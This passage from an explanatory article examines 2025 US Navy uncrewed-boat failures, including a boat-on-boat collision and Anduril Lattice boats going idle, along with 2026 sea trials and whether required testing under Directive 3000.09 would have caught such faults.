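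A few weeks later, an uncrewed boat stalled in another Navy test off California. While officials were trying to fix the software fault, a second uncrewed boat struck its starboard side, flew over its deck and landed in the water. Reuters, which published the story and a video on 20 August 2025, reported that the two boats were built by BlackSea and Saronic, another maker of uncrewed boats. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes a grey boat adrift and a black one approaching at high speed.

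The orders for that day are not public. At the vehicle level, the moving boat failed to avoid a boat that was not under power, the simplest case for collision avoidance. But it is unclear whether the moving boat's collision avoidance was on, whether its sensors detected the other boat, or whether a person was controlling it.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both this collision and the towing accident resulted from a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. That would be a failure at the interface between mission software and the vehicle, an interface that A-GRA standardises for aircraft. This explanation is plausible and the best available, but it comes from one anonymous source, and the Navy, BlackSea and Saronic all declined to comment.

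A fault of this kind could cause a collision in several ways. The stalled boat might fail to report that it had stopped, or report it too late, so the software directing the other boats would keep operating as if it would move out of the way. The outside software might also order a turn that the moving boat never receives. Reuters' source did not specify which messages failed, so the public evidence is not enough to tell these possibilities apart.

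Reuters also reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth close to $20 million. L3Harris's head of autonomy software said the company stood behind the safety of its product. The pause does not prove that L3Harris's software caused the collision.

### Boats that rejected their orders, May 2025

The earliest of the three 2025 failures happened in May, when the Navy was trying to launch 30 uncrewed boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically went to idle, according to a Wall Street Journal report of 27 November 2025 quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* They became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and personnel spent the night towing boats ashore, finishing at nine the next morning.

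Accounts differ on the scale of the failure. The extract in Law in Action puts the number of boats at 30, while The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, summarising the same report, says over a dozen went to idle. Both figures could be right if only some of the 30 boats stopped.

The Navy said that personnel had handled the exercise safely, but in a routine follow-up report four sailors complained of repeated safety and security violations and of misleading guidance from Anduril. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected and checked the software configuration.

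Anduril replied in a blog post to this and several other stories about failed tests. According to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company confirmed that several boats had needed a tow because of a software fault, and said it had fixed the fault before testing resumed. It argued that large trials are the right place to find such problems because they bring together systems built on different assumptions. It also said the reported failures were a small part of the thousands of tests it runs each year. In an interview for Semafor's *Anduril CEO*, chief executive Brian Schimpf portrayed the coverage as a consequence of disrupting an industry.

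Anduril's point about integration is good, but the total number of tests is weak evidence that this trial was ready to start. The sailors were worried about the software's settings, and Anduril could have tested the same program thousands of times with other settings.

The orders failed at the interface, where the boats received inputs but did not accept them. Neither side has publicly explained why. Idling may have been the correct response for each boat, since a boat that cannot interpret an order is usually safer at idle than moving without clear instructions. It was a poor response for the group, because drifting boats block other traffic and only a towboat could move them.

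### Sea trials in 2026

The Navy has since begun larger trials under different terms. The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare* (2026), an opinion piece by Josh Richards, reports that seven companies began taking uncrewed vessels to sea in summer 2026. The Navy had asked for ships that could travel 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots in waves of up to about eight feet while carrying up to 25 tonnes. Each company that completes its demonstration, due to end in December, receives $15 million and can compete for production orders.

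At 25 knots, the required voyage takes 100 hours. It is a demanding test of the engine and a useful test of the steering program, but it reveals much less about the levels above steering, because a ship can cross an ocean without sharing a task with another ship. Richards wants the Navy to place the prototypes repeatedly alongside destroyers, supply ships and Marines. He argues that only this would show how commanders can use them when communications are poor and whether the Navy asked for the right ship. Answering the first question would be operational testing of the whole chain of command, and answering the second would be validation.

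### Would the required tests have caught these failures?

All three failures of 2025 happened during trials, so in one sense testing caught them. It is more useful to compare those trials with a cheaper and safer test that engineers could have run earlier.

| Failure | Earlier test that could have revealed it | Does Directive 3000.09 require testing of such a system? |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot shootdown of the Tornado | Friendly aircraft with dead transponders fly past a battery that has lost its link to headquarters | Yes, but the directive did not exist in 2003 |
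| Towed boat | Operators send every possible message to a boat in tow mode, with its propeller removed | Probably not, because the boat was unarmed |
| Collision | A boat stops without warning in the path of another | Probably not, if both boats were unarmed |
| Lattice trial | One boat, and then a few, receive orders with the settings planned for the full trial | Probably not, if the boats were unarmed |

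It is unclear whether the 2025 boats counted as part of a weapon system, because a boat might count if the Navy intends to arm it later. Manson reports that the organisers of Replicator, the Pentagon programme behind the June test, were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel. Even if the boats did not count, other Navy safety rules would still have applied.

Today's requirement for realistic testing would probably have revealed each of the Patriot's weaknesses, but perhaps not the combination. Suppose a transponder failure, missing codes and a lost link to headquarters each occur in one test flight in 50. If the faults are independent, random testing would produce all three together only once in 125,000 flights, on average. Test planners therefore have to combine the faults deliberately, which they will do only if they suspect that the combination is dangerous.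 The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts supervised systems that defend bases against missile attack, such as Patriot, but they still have to go through verification and testing.

The towing accident is the easiest of the four to catch. If the boat has five modes and the dock console can send 40 different messages, there are 200 combinations, and engineers could try them all in a day. A model checker could also search sequences of messages, which would matter if one command removed the lock and another started autonomy mode. But neither method would reveal the fault unless someone had specified that no remote message may start the engine of a boat under tow. An engineer who thought of towing as happening before the test might easily leave that requirement out.

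An unexpectedly stationary boat is an obvious test for any collision-avoidance program, and using an inflatable target would have made it cheap to run. The test would have shown whether the program could detect such an obstacle. But if the cause was lost communication between one boat's systems and one supplier's software, an inflatable target would not have exposed the problem, because it sends no reports. Engineers would have needed to test those systems with that software and deliberately interrupt the messages between them. Until the Navy publishes the cause, outsiders cannot tell which test was missing.

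Whether a smaller test would have exposed the fault in the Lattice trial depends on what caused it. If the shared settings were wrong, a single boat would probably have rejected its orders at the dock. If the boats rejected their inputs only because 30 of them were using the same network, the fault would have appeared only as the number grew. A trial that went from one boat to three, then ten, then 30 would have covered both possibilities, and a failure before the last step would have left fewer boats to tow home.
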